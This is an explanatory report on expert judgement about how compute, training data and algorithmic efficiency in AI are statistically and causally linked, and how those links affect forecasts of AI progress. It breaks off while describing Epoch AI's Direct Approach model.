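# Expert judgement on how compute, data and algorithmic progress in AI depend on one another

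## What does it mean for compute, data and algorithmic progress to move together?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often start from the resources used to build AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, names three: compute, data and algorithmic advances. Forecasters project each input some years ahead, then combine the projections to estimate how capable future systems will be. To combine them, they must assume something about how the inputs relate. The same three projections will give different forecasts depending on whether fast growth in compute tends to come with fast improvement in algorithms or the two have little to do with each other.

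### The three inputs and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the AI research institute Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Because this growth compounds, forecasters usually measure it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so fivefold annual growth is about 0.7 OOMs a year.

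Training data are the text or other examples from which a model learns. Developers usually count them in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training datasets grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOM.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than compute or data, and estimates of its growth are very uncertain. It rises as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers estimate it by choosing a performance level and tracking how the compute requirement falls over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the requirement halved roughly every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. A later Epoch AI newsletter post, *The least understood driver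 of AI progress*, also counts training after the initial pretraining stage. Its best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

Forecasters track inputs partly because capabilities are hard to predict. Scaling laws, fitted curves relating model performance to resources, suggest that a tenfold increase in training compute improves performance by a fairly predictable amount, but no comparable rule predicts when a particular ability will appear. The inputs also matter for policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if algorithmic progress continued at the top of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That would weaken any rule that relies on a fixed compute threshold.

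To put compute and algorithms on one scale, researchers use effective compute: training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(algorithmic efficiency gain)

If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs). This follows from defining effective compute as training compute times efficiency, so it holds whether or not fast growth in one makes fast growth in the other more likely.

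### Why data does not simply add

Adding a third term of 0.4 OOM a year for data would count much of data's contribution twice.

The number of training tokens is part of training compute. For a standard language model, compute is approximately six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) times the number of training tokens, the rule that Patel and Han (2026) use in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. If compute grows fivefold and tokens grow 2.5-fold, parameters grow about twofold. Training on more tokens is therefore one way developers use the extra compute.

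Data quality enters through the other term, algorithmic efficiency. Researchers usually measure it there because a cleaner or better chosen dataset lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that most of what researchers record as algorithmic progress is better data, and small-scale experiments by Patel and Han suggest the same. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for this reason. A forecaster who treats data and algorithms as separate inputs therefore has to say which one includes data curation. Otherwise specialists in data and in algorithms may both count it.

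Classical scaling laws assume that a developer with enough compute will always have fresh tokens to train on. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) drops that assumption and distinguishes compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound regimes, according to what limits performance. More tokens are of little use to a developer who lacks the compute to train on them, and a developer who has run out of good text gains less from more compute. The value of an extra token therefore depends on the amount of compute, so a fixed coefficient on data cannot represent it.

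Inputs can interact in this way without their quantities depending on one another. A forecaster might think that text is worth more when chips are plentiful, and still hold that knowing the supply of text in 2030 would not change her forecast of the supply of chips. She has to represent the interaction in the formula that combines the inputs, and any dependence she believes in through the probabilities she gives to their quantities.

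### Where dependence comes from

Dependence between the inputs can arise in at least three ways, and they have different consequences.

*Functional dependence.* Sometimes the usefulness of one input depends on the amount of another. The identity above treats the efficiency gain as a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute. For a given amount of compute used by an old algorithm, the function gives the factor by which a new algorithm can cut that amount and still reach the same performance. The paper compares the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the Transformer, on which current models build. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest performance target and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The models were small, so the exact figures may not hold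 for frontier models.

If the efficiency gain rises with effective compute to the power 0.2, for example, an extra OOM of training compute also raises efficiency by 0.25 OOMs, so effective compute grows by 1.25 OOMs. In a forecast, uncertainty about future compute then also makes future efficiency uncertain, with higher compute implying higher efficiency.

The strength of the link between compute and algorithmic efficiency depends on the algorithm used as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers trained with increasing compute, using a mixture-of-experts design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster could reasonably report strong dependence between compute and efficiency with the first baseline and none with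 the second, so a question about this dependence has no definite answer unless it specifies the baseline.

*Causal dependence.* A change in one input can also cause a change in another. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experimental compute as an input to algorithmic improvement and asks when a shortage of it would hold research back. How much this matters is disputed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated whether researchers' labour can replace research compute. The two were strong substitutes in their baseline model. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and compute became strong complements, meaning that extra labour achieves little without extra compute.

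Algorithmic progress can be positively linked to experimental compute but negatively linked to training compute, though. Research and development takes up the bulk of AI companies' spending on compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a company with a fixed stock of chips uses more of them for experiments, it has fewer for its largest training run. Better algorithms may then come with less training compute. Across companies or years with different budgets, the two would more likely rise together.

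*Common causes.* Investment can drive several inputs even where none of them affects another. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count, while chip performance per dollar has grown only about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, so spending appears to explain most of the recent growth in training compute. The same companies pay for research staff, experiments and data. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, covers part of this. In the model, investment buys chips and also pays for the hardware and software research that makes each dollar of chips go further, but data is left out. If investors lost confidence, compute and algorithmic progress would probably both slow down. A forecaster unsure about future investment should therefore treat the two as dependent. If the forecaster already knew the path of investment, only the functional and causal links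 would remain as reasons to do so.

We cannot distinguish these cases from a historical correlation alone, but some forecasts depend on which one holds. For example, an export control might cut a country's supply of chips but leave its investment in AI unchanged. Algorithmic research could continue much as before if investment were the only link between compute and algorithmic progress, but if there were also a strong causal or functional link, the control would hold back algorithmic efficiency too.

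### How to describe dependence

Three kinds of probability distribution can describe a person's beliefs about several quantities. A marginal distribution gives the probabilities for one quantity alone. A joint distribution gives them for every combination of values of the quantities. A conditional distribution gives the probabilities for one quantity once the value of another is known.

Take two forecasters who each give a 50% chance that training compute will grow fast over some period and a 50% chance that algorithmic efficiency will. Their marginal distributions are identical. Their joint distributions need not be:

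| Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Both grow fast | 25% | 40% |
| Only compute grows fast | 25% | 10% |
| Only efficiency grows fast | 25% | 10% |
| Neither grows fast | 25% | 40% |

Forecaster A treats compute and efficiency as independent, so on learning that compute has grown fast, A still gives fast efficiency growth a 50% chance. Forecaster B treats them as dependent, giving a 50% chance to fast compute growth and a 40% chance to fast growth in both, so B moves to 80% on the same news. You cannot see this difference from the marginal distributions alone.

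Specifying a full joint distribution soon becomes laborious. With three inputs and only three levels for each, there are 27 combinations and 26 probabilities to state, against six for the three marginal distributions. Analysts therefore often summarise dependence with a correlation, a number from -1 to 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It depends on the scale, so measuring compute in FLOP or in OOMs can give different values for the same beliefs. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so taking logarithms doesn't change it. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the percentiles of the two quantities. Under the usual assumption that the expected percentile of one quantity changes linearly with the percentile of the other, a rank correlation of 0.5 means that learning efficiency is at its 90th percentile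 raises the expected percentile of compute from the 50th to the 70th.

The remaining step is to join the marginals and the dependence into one distribution. A copula is the function that does this. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, set out the method for forecasts that rest on expert judgement. Its foundation is Sklar's theorem of 1959, by which any joint distribution splits into its marginal distributions and a copula. For three quantities:

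F(x, y, z) = C[F₁(x), F₂(y), F₃(z)]

Here F₁(x) is the probability that the first quantity, say training compute, is at or below x, and F₂ and F₃ are defined the same way for the other two. F is the probability that all three are at or below their given values. The copula C takes only percentiles as inputs, so it describes all of the dependence between the three quantities but contains no information about FLOP or tokens. For example, the chance that all three fall below their medians is 12.5% if they are independent, because the copula then multiplies the three percentiles, and 50% if they rise and fall in lockstep.

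An analyst has to choose a copula. Clemen and Reilly favour the normal copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the multivariate normal distribution but accepts marginals of any shape. For the three AI inputs, it needs three marginal distributions and three rank correlations, one for each pair. This greatly reduces what the analyst must specify, but makes the model less general. Other copulas with the same rank correlations can give quite different probabilities that several inputs reach extreme values together. Pairwise correlations also miss relationships that change direction. If both an abundance and a severe shortage of good data spurred work on efficiency, the rank correlation could be near zero despite a strong relationship.

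### Dependence as a property of belief

Forecasters A and B disagree about dependence, but neither need have made a mistake in reasoning if probability is subjective, meaning that it expresses a person's degree of belief. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, call two quantities independent for a person if information about one would not change that person's beliefs about the other. Dependence is the absence of independence, so whether two quantities are dependent for an expert is a matter of what that expert knows, and an expert with different knowledge may consider them independent.

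Forecaster A might think that algorithmic progress depends on a few ideas whose timing has little to do with money. Forecaster B might think that investment drives both inputs and be very unsure how much investment there will be. Each view is coherent, meaning that a single joint distribution can satisfy all of its judgements. One may still prove more accurate than the other, since coherent beliefs can fit the world badly.

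Coherence limits the correlations one person can give. If someone puts the rank correlation between compute and efficiency at 0.9, and that between compute and data also at 0.9, their correlation between efficiency and data must be at least 0.62. An analyst who collects each correlation from a different expert may end up with a set that no possible distribution fits, even if every expert is coherent.

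This difficulty is acute in AI forecasting, where each specialist may know about only one of the inputs. An analyst of chip supply can give a well-founded marginal distribution for training compute but have little idea what a year of fast growth in chip supply implies for algorithmic progress. Anyone who builds a forecast from such specialists' judgements faces two questions. Can specialists reliably report how their own input depends on the others? And which ways of questioning them, splitting the forecast into parts and pooling the answers capture the dependence that no single specialist can see?

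## What is known about how the three inputs are linked?

To judge whether specialists can report these links correctly, we need some idea of what the links are. Researchers have a fairly exact rule for how compute and data should grow together, but their estimates of how compute and algorithms are linked conflict, and they know very little about the link between data and algorithms.

### Compute and data

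The link between compute and data depends largely on developers' choices. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller model on many. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who introduced the Chinchilla model, found instead that the dataset should grow about as fast as the model.

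Their rule comes from a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. In the version that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model with N parameters trained on D tokens has the loss

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

No amount of training removes the first term, 1.69. The second term shrinks as the model (N) grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset (D) grows. Compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a given compute budget looks for the N and D that minimize the loss. The best D grows as compute to the power 0.55, so a tenfold increase in compute calls for about 3.5 times as many tokens, compared with 1.9 times under the 2020 advice.

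If compute grows fivefold a year, tokens grow about 2.4-fold under the newer rule. An expert who assumed that every developer follows that rule might conclude that compute and data are almost perfectly correlated.

That would be too confident, because developers often depart from the rule. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on the same body of text whatever their size, so the version with 405 billion parameters used about fifty times as much compute as the version with 8 billion, but no more data. Gundlach and colleagues note that for many other models, nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers followed.

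A shortage of text would weaken the link further. If a developer has balanced model and dataset as the formula recommends and then runs out of new tokens, enlarging the model can still shrink the second term, but the third does not change. No amount of extra compute can then bring the loss below the level that a fiftyfold increase would have reached if the dataset had grown too. (The formula assumes every token is new, so it omits any gain from repeated or synthetic text.) A forecaster who expects such a shortage should expect compute and data to rise together until the text runs out and only compute to rise after that, a pattern that a single correlation cannot express.

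Researchers disagree about whether the ceiling is near. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites several papers that predict a lack of high-quality data will hold capabilities back, and one that does not. It also found very few public estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so outside experts have little evidence to use.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that this progress is mostly independent of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that compute requirements halved about every eight months, used a loss formula like the one above but let each parameter and each token count for more over time. This improvement depended only on the date, so the formula gave every developer in a given year the same efficiency, whatever its compute budget. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence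 Explosion* (2026) reports a similar pace in image classification, where compute requirements halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

The language-model estimate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced it. They first ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer, swapping one component at a time for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most components were worth less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvements gave a 7.9-fold advantage over the older LSTM design, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual results. Adding generous estimates from other papers for innovations they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

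They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They assumed that loss could not fall below 1.9, and found that the loss above that floor scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. On these figures, the Transformer's advantage keeps growing, with each tenfold increase in its compute multiplying its efficiency relative to the LSTM by about 2.4.

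When extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the gain from moving from LSTMs to Transformers is 352-fold. The gain from switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's also grows with scale, and contributes another factor of 3.7. Including the innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total.

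The 88% is a share of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The same two changes would account for about 72% of the full 22,000-fold estimate. The total is also sensitive to assumptions, because the extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude in compute. When they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% up or down, holding performance fixed at the low end of their experiments, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes still made up most of the gain in every version. An expert could therefore reasonably believe that past efficiency gains depended on compute while being very unsure how much.

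More recent work on benchmark scores takes a different approach. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They then related each model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this model, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the two effects would have been hard to separate by fitting k and b to all models at once. The researchers therefore estimated k within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

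However, the estimates differed between families, with annual gains of fivefold and fourfold for the first two and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that k stays the same as algorithms improve, which rules out the kind of change that Gundlach and colleagues found between LSTMs and Transformers. Ho, Denain and colleagues say that they lacked the data to test this assumption.

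*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It splits their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the contributions of compute, release period, developer and individual model. Algorithmic progress shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5 over the period. The compute used for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

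In the same analysis, developers that trained larger models tended to use compute less efficiently, which is a hint of a negative link, although the relationship was not statistically significant. The highest-scoring model, GPT-4.5, was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model. Mertens and colleagues also found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after allowing for developer and release period. A forecaster asked about "algorithmic efficiency" in a given year could be thinking of the average model, the largest or the most efficient, and the link with compute may differ between them.

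| Source | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Link with compute in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | about 2.8-fold | None; efficiency depends on the year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | about 2.1-fold | Gains grow with compute |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on 38 benchmarks | about 6-fold (1 to 50) | None; same gain at every scale |
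| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks that models complete | about 3.5-fold (2 to 37) | None; same gain at every scale |
| Mertens and colleagues | Scores on MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | about 3.4-fold, annualised | None; same gain at every scale |

Four of the five estimates assume there is no scale dependence, so their rough agreement on the rate is not evidence against it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a wider range of published estimates, from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Some of that spread arises because certain estimates cover only pretraining, while others also include everything developers do to a model afterwards.

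### Does spending on compute produce better algorithms?

Compute may help researchers find better algorithms, as well as increasing the gains from existing ones. Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of this effect to examine what would happen if growth in compute slowed. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate.

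The first equation makes time horizon, Y, a function of effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes research. Efficiency improves at a rate that depends on its current level and on experimental compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter λ says how much extra experiments help, and β says how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

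growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experimental compute are fixed shares of a company's research budget, both grow at the same rate as the total. Time-horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halves, algorithmic progress and time-horizon growth halve too. Under OpenAI's compute projections, as the press reported them in 2025, the model delays the arrival of a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033.

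The result depends on several assumptions. The model leaves out research labour, both human and artificial, so AI systems in it cannot speed up algorithmic progress by doing research. In the model, adjusting to slower compute growth takes on the order of months, and F is a power law, so each extra OOM of effective compute multiplies time horizon by the same factor.

Whitfill and colleagues checked only the last of these directly. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope relating log time horizon to log compute explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how each model balanced parameters and data. But they tested only two families, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. The check also doesn't test the second equation, because time horizon could be a power law in effective compute even if experiments contributed nothing to better algorithms.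 Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge that other models fit the same observations.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This small change is a slightly misleading guide to how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, since most of the 45% comes from having less training compute. If compute had been growing fivefold a year and staff 1.6-fold, their parameters imply that halving compute growth would slow algorithmic progress alone by about 31%.

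Suppose, for example, that compute grows by 0.70 OOMs a year and algorithmic efficiency by 0.48, so effective compute grows by 1.18. Compute growth then halves to 0.35. If algorithmic progress continues as before, effective compute grows by 0.83 OOMs a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it grows by 0.59. The version with human researchers gives about 0.68. After five years, the two extremes differ by 1.2 OOMs, or a factor of 16.

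The middle figure is based on the assumption that hiring continues despite the slowdown. It might if a chip shortage caused the slowdown. If investors had lost interest, companies would probably hire fewer researchers too, and the result would move back towards 0.59.

It also depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the percentage by which they increase compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Its two models gave conflicting answers. The baseline model gave 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are substitutes. The version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that they are strong complements.

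Twenty-seven observations are too few to show which version is right. The paper also had no direct figures for research compute, and assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. An error in the ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, the results from both versions could be wrong.

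### Can better algorithms raise spending on compute?

Algorithmic progress may also lead to more compute and data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models bring in more revenue, and the revenue pays for chips and data. A forecaster who learns that algorithms have improved quickly should then expect more compute a few years later. The paper models this loop but does not measure it, assuming that a 1% rise in output raises the rate at which compute and data accumulate by 1%. It also notes that outside investors currently fund most of the spending, so compute may depend more on investors' expectations of AI than on its revenue to date.

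There is also a shorter loop through research, in which more capable models help to find better algorithms, which produce more capable models. Extra training compute feeds into this loop too. The paper calculates that the process would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Its rough estimate of that increase since coding agents arrived is 9%, and rising. If that is right, the link between compute and algorithms could become stronger than ever, in which case an expert who accurately reported the historical relationship would understate the new one.

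Better algorithms might instead reduce compute spending. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, imagines two companies competing to release the best product. If one has much better algorithms, it can win with a modest dataset and has no reason to pay for a bigger one. The same reasoning would apply to compute. This seems less plausible for companies that want the most capable model they can get, so whether better algorithms raise or lower compute spending depends on what the companies are trying to do.

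### Data and algorithmic efficiency

The link between data and algorithmic progress has the least evidence, partly because better data usually counts as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, but they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the claimed gain from one newer dataset was tenfold.

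The quantity of data and algorithmic efficiency might be positively or negatively correlated. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because the same engineering skill produces both. Better algorithms could also make large datasets less necessary. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the 2024 study of language models argued that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each token. If so, fast progress would relieve a shortage of text, and a forecaster might expect developers to need new data least in the years when algorithms are best.

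Whitfill shows that a link between data and algorithms can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose some companies have better algorithms than others in the same year, in ways the researcher cannot observe. If these companies also use more data, a regression will attribute some of the gains from better algorithms to data and underestimate algorithmic progress. If they use less data, the regression will overestimate it. He ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between unobserved algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

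These numbers depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much companies differ, but there is some evidence of a real problem. In controlled experiments, the exponent on data in the loss formula is around 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. If hidden differences in algorithms explained the whole gap, the study would have overstated algorithmic progress roughly ninefold. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

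### Why past trends cannot settle the question

Whitfill's simulations suggest that researchers cannot estimate how fast algorithms improve without knowing how algorithmic quality is related to the other inputs. If so, they cannot use the estimate as independent evidence about that relationship.

Smooth growth makes this worse, because any two quantities that rise steadily will be highly correlated over time, whatever the reason. In the example where compute grows by 0.70 OOMs a year and efficiency by 0.48, one account is that efficiency grows by 0.48 each year regardless of compute. Another is that each OOM of compute brings 0.69 OOMs of efficiency and nothing else has any effect. Both accounts produce the same history, with a correlation of 1 between the two levels. They differ only in what happens when compute growth changes. If it halved to 0.35 OOMs a year, compute and efficiency together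 would grow by 0.83 OOMs a year on the first account and 0.59 on the second.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the same possibility about the real data. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so apparent progress over time could largely be the effect of scale.

To tell such accounts apart, researchers would need to see whether efficiency grew unusually fast in the same years as compute. Annual growth rates from 2012 to 2023 give only 11 pairs to compare. If their correlation came out at 0.3, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.37 to 0.76, even with perfect measurements. Researchers also can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from the performance that remains after they subtract the effect of compute. If they overestimate that effect, they will underestimate the efficiency of the models with the most compute, which can make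 compute and efficiency look negatively correlated when they are not.

Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capabilities at the frontier began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024, and they connect recent gains with the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Algorithmic progress may have sped up without faster growth in compute. But their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also describes compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain, so we cannot tell whether compute growth changed at the same time.

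Experiments would provide better evidence. Whitfill suggests randomly assigning compute or algorithms, or finding an outside event that changed companies' compute without affecting their algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but says this would be expensive. Its cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

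## How much does dependence change a forecast, and how do current models treat it?

The historical record does not settle how compute and algorithmic efficiency are linked, so forecasters have to make an assumption. Their choice does not change the average number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute will grow, but it can greatly change the chance of very fast or very slow growth.

### What correlation does to a sum

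Let X be the growth in training compute over some period and Y the growth in algorithmic efficiency, both in OOMs, so that effective compute grows by X + Y. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation (sd) is the square root of the variance. If E stands for an average over all the possibilities and μ for a mean, then

Var(X + Y) = E[((X − μX) + (Y − μY))²]

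Multiplying out the square gives

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 E[(X − μX)(Y − μY)]

The average in the last term is the covariance, which is positive if X and Y tend to be above their means together and below them together. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation, ρ, so

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2ρ × sd(X) × sd(Y)

Take a forecaster who expects compute to grow by 3 OOMs over five years, with an sd of 0.8, and algorithmic efficiency by 2 OOMs, with an sd of 0.6. If both distributions are normal and a normal copula joins them, the total is normal too, with a mean of 5 OOMs. Its spread depends on ρ:

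| Correlation | sd of the total | 80% interval (OOMs) | Chance of at least 6.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.72 | 4.1 to 5.9 | 1.9% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 3.4 to 6.6 | 10.9% |

The chance of at least 5 OOMs is 50% in every row. Raising the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 multiplies the chance of at least 6.5 OOMs by almost six.

Correlation between the inputs' growth rates also changes the spread of forecast dates but not the median. If a milestone requires 6.5 OOMs and each input grows at a constant but uncertain rate, the median arrival is 6.5 years away at any correlation. The 80% interval runs from 5.5 to 8.0 years at a correlation of −0.5, and from 5.0 to 9.4 years at 0.5. The correlation therefore matters to a government preparing for an early arrival, though not to someone who only wants a median date.

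Changing the correlation leaves the average forecast unchanged only if growth is measured in orders of magnitude. As a multiple of today's effective compute, the median is 100,000-fold at every correlation, but the mean rises from about 400,000-fold at a correlation of −0.5 to 1.4 million-fold at 0 and 5.1 million-fold at 0.5, because a few very fast outcomes dominate it.

### When correlation matters less, and when it matters more

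Most AI forecasts also need an estimate of how much effective compute a milestone requires, and forecasters are often far less sure of that than of growth rates. If the requirement in the example has a mean of 6.5 OOMs and an sd of 3, and is independent of the growth, the chance of meeting it within five years is 31% when the correlation between compute and algorithms is −0.5 and 32% when it is 0.5. The correlation still affects how much effective compute there will be, but hardly affects the date of the milestone.

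Correlation matters more when progress needs several things at once. In a review of timeline models, Epoch AI describes a forecast for whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. Emulation needs hardware, funding, brain scans and neuroscience, so it arrives only when the last of these is ready. If each has a 50% chance of being ready by a given year, the chance that all four are ready is 6% if they are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated.

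Correlation therefore changes both the median date and the tails in this case. The emulation forecast treats its four parts as independent, but the review notes that rapid progress in scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. If so, the forecast puts emulation too late, given its own estimates for the parts. AI forecasts would have the same problem if a shortage of either compute or data were enough to stop progress.

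### Links in equations and links between parameters

A forecasting model can represent dependence in its equations, for example by making algorithmic progress speed up when compute grows faster. It can also represent dependence in its uncertainty about the parameters, the numbers in those equations. Modellers usually express this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model thousands of times with newly drawn parameter values and count how often each result occurs. A model can have many equations linking its inputs and still draw every parameter independently.

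Whitfill and colleagues derived a long-run equation that illustrates the difference. In this equation, algorithmic efficiency grows r = λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If training compute grows at the same rate as experimental compute, r has a mean of 0.67 and an sd of 0.09, and compute grows as in the table, then algorithmic growth has a mean of 2 OOMs and an sd of 0.6, as before.

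Even if the modeller draws r and compute growth independently, growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency will have a correlation of 0.89, because the equation makes one depend on the other. The chance of at least 6.5 orders of magnitude is about 13.5%, twice the figure for unlinked inputs.

The modeller may have left out another link, though. Investors might spend more on compute if research responds well to it, so r and compute growth would tend to be high together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the chance rises to about 16%. A simulation that draws them independently would then give intervals that are too narrow, despite the feedback in its equations.

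Independent draws can also make intervals too wide. If efficiency has grown by 0.48 OOMs a year and compute by 0.70, then λ/β should be about 0.69 according to the equation. A high λ with a high β fits that history as well as a low λ with a low β, so anyone estimating them from it should treat the two as positively correlated. If each is uncertain by about 30%, their ratio is uncertain by about 42% when they are drawn independently, but by only 30% when their correlation is 0.5. Knowing that a model samples its parameters independently is therefore not enough to tell whether its intervals are too wide or too narrow.

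### Models that project the inputs separately

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the starting point for several later models. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or all the computation in evolution. She then projected when developers could afford that much compute, using separate estimates of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and willingness to spend. In her model, higher spending buys more compute but does not lead to better algorithms.

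Epoch AI reports that the anchors ranged from about 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP and that the model's median date was 2052. The compute requirement was so uncertain that a correlation between the growth rates would probably have changed the overall distribution very little.

In 2023, Epoch AI published a model built on what it calls the Direct Approach, which estimates the requirement from scaling laws instead of from biology. The simulation draws a growth rate for spending, one for algorithmic efficiency and one for gains from specialised hardware, along with limits on spending and on algorithmic progress. Transformative AI arrives in the first year in which

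algorithmic gain × investment × FLOP per dollar > FLOP requirement

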